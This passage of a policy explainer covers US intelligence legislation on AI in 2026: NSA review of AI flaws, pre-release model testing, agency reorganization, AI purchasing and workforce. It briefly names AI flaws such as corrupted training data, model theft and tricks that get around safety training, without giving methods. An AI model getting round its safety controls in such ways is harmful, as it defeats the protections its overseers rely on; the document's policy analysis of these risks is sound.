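Section 710 would give the NSA director 90 days to evaluate whether this process suits flaws in AI systems, such as those that let attackers corrupt training data, steal a model or get around its safety controls. These flaws can be harder to fix than ordinary software bugs, which often require changing only a few lines of code. For example, a trick that gets around a model's safety training may keep working in slightly different forms. The director would also consider whether reporting AI flaws would overwhelm companies with notices.

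If the director found that the process was unsuitable for AI flaws and that the public interest justified reviewing them, the NSA would have 30 days to set up a way to review them. The director would also brief the intelligence committees on flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. If attackers can use AI to find the same flaw quickly, keeping it secret gives the government less of an advantage and leaves the public at greater risk.

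The bill gives this evaluation to the NSA, which has an interest in the result because it uses software flaws to collect intelligence as well as helping to fix them. The director would have to consult the heads of the CIA and the FBI, which can also use secret flaws for intelligence or investigations. Consulting CISA or AI companies would be optional.

### Does the center test models before release?

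The NSA has a major role in the government's 2026 arrangements for early access to AI models, but the center's part is unclear. An executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the NSA director decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models." The order does not name the center.

Developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. However, Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. They cannot veto the director's decision that a model is covered.

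The White House completed the voluntary framework for this arrangement on time in August 2026 but did not disclose its contents, according to The Next Web. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the tests and the threshold for a covered model are classified, and that the order does not require the government to publish the framework.

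The Commerce Department has its own AI testing center, which reached agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). These tests take place in classified environments and cover national security risks more broadly.

The NSA director could assign some of the work under the June order to the AI Security Center, because the 2025 act allows the center to take on other functions. Section 704 would make pre-release testing one of the center's legal duties. A developer could then receive separate requests for the same model from the Commerce Department, the officials carrying out the June order, and the NSA for its test-bed. The bill does not coordinate these programs. The test-bed would, however, give outside researchers a legal basis for publishing their findings.

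### A new name and a reorganized NSA

The NSA probably renamed the center between September 29, when Trump issued his order on the new term, and October 20, when the agency used the new name in a press release. The committee's August report used the old name. The new name does not mean that the center works only on AI more capable than people. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

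The NSA's reorganization could change the AI Security Center more. General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command, told staff in early September that he would replace the agency's directorates with five "mission centers." Anonymous sources cited by Matishak (2026) in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* said these would cover China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Rudd wants intelligence to reach military users faster. The new centers are due to be fully operational by January 2027.

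Former NSA chief Nakasone called the overhaul "probably needed" but warned that its success would depend on how the NSA carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). Matishak reports that many current and former officials consider the last major reorganization, about a decade ago, a failure. The NSA abandoned another plan that it began around the start of Trump's second term.

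In September it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and therefore to the AI Security Center inside it. The NSA could move the AI Security Center to the new mission center for AI or the one for cybersecurity. The agency's web page, which already uses the new name, still lists the AI Security Center as part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

The 2025 act requires the AI Security Center to be within the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The NSA would probably need Congress to change the law before it could close the Collaboration Center or move the AI Security Center elsewhere. Section 704 of the committee's bill amends the same part of the act but leaves this requirement in place.

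## How has the committee tried to speed up AI purchasing and build the workforce?

The committee wants intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, especially from commercial companies, and to reuse what other agencies already have. Section 6602 of the 2026 act covers reuse and requires agencies to track how well their AI performs. The committee's 2027 bill would send a few employees to technology companies for a year. It would also repeal the laws behind two ODNI offices that deal with data and new technology.

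### Why adoption is slow

Agencies collect data under different legal authorities and keep much of it in separate systems, partly to protect their sources. An AI tool that searches one agency's files may be unable to search another's, or may need a new legal review before it can.

Intelligence agencies can be slow to use even public data. In its report *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complains that they have "struggled to identify and utilize open source data" on China's influence abroad. Datasets covering 20,985 Chinese development projects in 165 countries were already publicly available.

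Security approval causes further delay. An official must authorize new software before an agency runs it on a classified network, and a second agency may repeat the review because its own official answers for any breach. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (2025) included a section on "accelerating review of artificial intelligence capabilities for deployment" in its 2026 bill. The Senate report describes a similar problem with the secure rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence, though it does not discuss repeated software reviews. The Senate bill called for a plan to track approvals of these rooms in one system for the whole intelligence community.

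Long contracts are a poor fit for AI because a model can be out of date before a large program delivers it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images, is moving away from large, rigid programs, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. The Senate's 2026 bill would have required the DNI to plan faster purchasing at every agency, with a preference for commercial products. It also proposed a fund to help move proven products from research into production, with priority for small businesses and companies new to defense work.

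Outside experts often need a security clearance before an agency can describe its problem to them. Section 6310 of the 2026 act has the DNI study whether people who left the agencies within the past five years could keep their access to classified information. The report was due in mid-April 2026. The committee also worries about granting access too freely. Its 2026 bill would have required a report on employees who received access without meeting the usual vetting standards.

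### The data strategy and the technology roadmap

ODNI tried to address some of these problems in a data strategy for 2023 to 2025, published in July 2023. In it, ODNI warned that agencies were not putting data and AI to use fast enough to keep their advantage over rivals. The strategy had four goals: manage data from collection to disposal, make it usable across agencies, work more with outside partners, and train employees to use data. AI depended on the first two because a model is of little use if it cannot find or read an agency's records.

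ODNI followed this in May 2024 with an information technology roadmap to 2030, which covered cloud computing, cybersecurity, data sharing and large-scale use of AI.

The public evidence of results is indirect but suggests that the data problem outlasted the strategy. In late 2025 the House committee's bill still had a section on harmonizing agencies' policies for training AI on classified data. In 2026 Lieutenant General James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was still stressing the need to organize data so machines could take over analysts' routine tasks. NGA has made some progress with its own data. GovCIO Media reports that companies can test their systems on a collection of more than 200 terabytes.

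The strategy's term has now ended. NSPM-11's order to share AI data and models covers some of the same ground.

### What the 2026 act says about buying AI

The Senate's AI purchasing provisions began as amendments by Warner. They would have made intelligence agencies follow the AI purchasing rules that the White House budget office wrote for civilian agencies in April 2025. Negotiations with the House changed the package. The final act's table of contents lists only four sections in the AI part, and one of them bans the Chinese AI application DeepSeek.

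| Subject | Committee's 2026 bill | Final 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing and performance | Apply the civilian purchasing rules | Section 6602 on reuse and tracking |
| Publicly available models | Cover those used for intelligence | Section 6603, on those hosted in classified environments |
| High-impact AI | Set requirements | No separate AI section |
| Evaluating training data | Clarify its legal effect | No separate AI section; the accompanying statement encourages it |

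The change on publicly available models could affect analysts who use them on unclassified networks. The Senate wording would have covered that use, but Congress's final version might not, judging by its title, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Policies of the Intelligence Community*.

Intelligence agencies follow special rules when they "collect" information about Americans. An agency might therefore avoid examining a model's training data if doing so could help make its use of the model count as collection. Warner's provision on training data said that such an evaluation should not determine whether using the model counts as collection. In the statement accompanying the act, the two committees encourage these evaluations and want agencies to avoid, as far as practicable, public models found to contain information on Americans that the vendor obtained unlawfully.

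U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* opens with a subsection on the agencies' own chief AI officers. The section also requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to identify commonly used AI that other agencies could adopt without major changes. Each agency must track and evaluate its AI, whether it bought the system or built it. The Senate Intelligence Committee and the House committee expect this to include at least four practices:

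- record where the data used to train, adjust or run the system came from, if that information is readily available
- keep testing the system, the vendor's offerings and the measures for managing risk, including in real-world conditions
- set conditions for retraining the system or taking it out of use
- monitor after purchase whether the system achieves its documented purpose, where appropriate

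These practices are not mandatory, and their wording allows exceptions. A vendor could make the first practice almost meaningless by keeping its training data secret, because the information would then not be readily available.

### An example: buying a tool to find ships

Suppose NGA wants to buy a commercial AI system that finds ships in satellite images. It first asks the vendor where the training images came from. The vendor supplies a model card, a short document describing the model and its data. The card shows that most of the images were of large ports in clear weather, so NGA knows to test the system on images of small harbors and cloudy days.

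The vendor could run a quick test on its own computers, but NGA needs to know how the system handles secret images on a classified network. Testing there takes longer because the software needs security approval and the testers need clearances. NGA could save time by starting with a small group of analysts who still check every image themselves.

The contract then sets the conditions for retraining or removing the model. It might require the vendor to retrain the model if it misses more than one in ten known ships, and let NGA switch it off if the next version does no better. NGA would also measure whether analysts find ships sooner. A very accurate system could still fail this test if it raised so many false alarms that checking them took more time than the system saved.

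If the system worked, the chief information officer could recommend it to other agencies. A naval intelligence office might avoid building its own, but it could learn little from NGA's tests about how well the system handles images from a different sensor. The office would save the most time by accepting NGA's security review and repeating only the performance tests its own images required.

Speed and checking would conflict most when the vendor released a new version. Under NSPM-11, the government would have to approve any material change. Approving every update immediately would weaken the testing, while repeating every test for each update could leave analysts with an old model. NGA could rerun a fixed set of difficult images on each version and reserve full testing for major changes. The four practices do not specify how much retesting is enough.

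### More models, and the people to check them

The NSA's leaders want to move quickly. Tim Kosiba, the deputy director, said in August 2026 that the NSA wanted access to all AI models and was talking to the leading developers. He did not say which models the NSA uses or whether any company had given the agency a model before release (Bennet, 2026, *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access*).

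The House committee plans to increase funding for frontier models, which would help pay for this kind of access. Federal News Network reports that the money is for intelligence and cyber work, but the House bill's public text gives no figures. The Senate bill's classified annex could also contain money for frontier models, so outsiders cannot tell which committee would spend more.

Even Congress could have trouble tracking how the extra AI money is spent. According to the House bill, a significant amount of intelligence funding does not appear in the budget documents that agencies send to the committees, and only one intelligence agency has achieved a clean financial audit. The bill would require agencies to modernize the business systems they use to track spending, which would help Congress see what the extra AI money bought.

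The NSA expects AI to change analysts' work soon. David Imbordino, its cybersecurity chief, said in September that AI could let the agency "triage so much more" of the data it collects. Analysts can currently spend days or weeks comparing scattered pieces of information, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Imbordino was describing what the NSA hopes to do and gave no measured results.

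Kosiba said that a person would always have to "double-, triple-check" AI output for compliance with the law, and that models could not replace analysts' creative thinking. Checking the output would catch some bad results but could miss important messages that the AI left out. If a system sorts a million messages and passes on a hundred, a person can read the hundred, but an important message among the rest would go unnoticed unless someone also checked a sample of them.

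### Two offices the 2027 bill would abolish

Section 303 of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence bill would repeal the laws establishing two parts of ODNI, the intelligence community's Chief Data Officer and its Innovation Unit. Congress wrote the Chief Data Officer position into law in the early 2020s so that one official would represent the community on data and align its policies with the Defense Department's. Congress created the Innovation Unit in the 2024 Intelligence Authorization Act to find useful commercial technology and help agencies take it from prototype to regular use.

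Under the repeals, the DNI would have to close the Innovation Unit within 90 days of enactment but could keep a Chief Data Officer, because that post would lose only its basis in law.

The committee had proposed both repeals a year earlier, in the same part of its 2026 bill as cuts to ODNI's staff. In its report on that bill, the committee made no specific complaint about either office, which suggests that its main aim was to shrink ODNI.

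There is a reasonable case for abolishing them. Agencies do most of their own buying, and ODNI already has a chief information officer whose work overlaps with data policy. Agencies can also find new technology through their own research offices or In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that the CIA helped set up in 1999. A separate unit may add more coordination without getting a product approved any sooner.

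However, a small company with no contacts in the agencies may need a central office to approach. The committee's 2026 bill paired the repeals with a proposed fund for moving products into production, but the 2027 bill does not include one. The case for keeping the data post is stronger, because incompatible data can hold up almost any shared AI project. The chief information officer will also find fewer systems to reuse if agencies cannot agree on how to label and share their records.

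### The fellowship and the retirement problem

The 2027 bill would create the Ben Sasse Intelligence Community Technology Fellowship, named after a former Republican senator from Nebraska who served on the committee. The CIA, NSA, NGA, Defense Intelligence Agency and National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, would each choose two employees a year. The ten fellows could spend a year at companies or other outside organizations that work on advanced technology.

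Each fellow would then owe two years of service. Fellows who left early without good reason would have to repay the cost of the fellowship, though a technology company that wanted to hire one might offer to pay it. The agreement would also bar fellows from misusing what they know about an agency's purchases to benefit their host. It would not stop them from later helping to choose between the host and its competitors, although general federal ethics rules might.

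Ten people a year could bring back useful knowledge of how companies build and test AI, but they would not make up for a wider loss of staff. Former NSA director Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, warned in October 2026 that 13.5% of the government's national security workforce, which extends beyond the NSA, could retire immediately. Half of that workforce is over 50 and only 10% is under 30, according to figures he cited in Otto's report. He also pointed out that agencies compete with private companies for technical talent.

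The bill would cut some existing support for training. It would repeal the law on cross-disciplinary education in the intelligence community, end the community's Foreign Languages Program, and move the National Intelligence University's functions to the Defense Department's university.

Buyouts and early retirements under the Trump administration have reduced the pool of experienced analysts, according to Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis*. AI could take over some of their routine work, but agencies need experienced analysts to notice when an AI system has produced a plausible but wrong answer, which new employees may not be able to do even with better tools.
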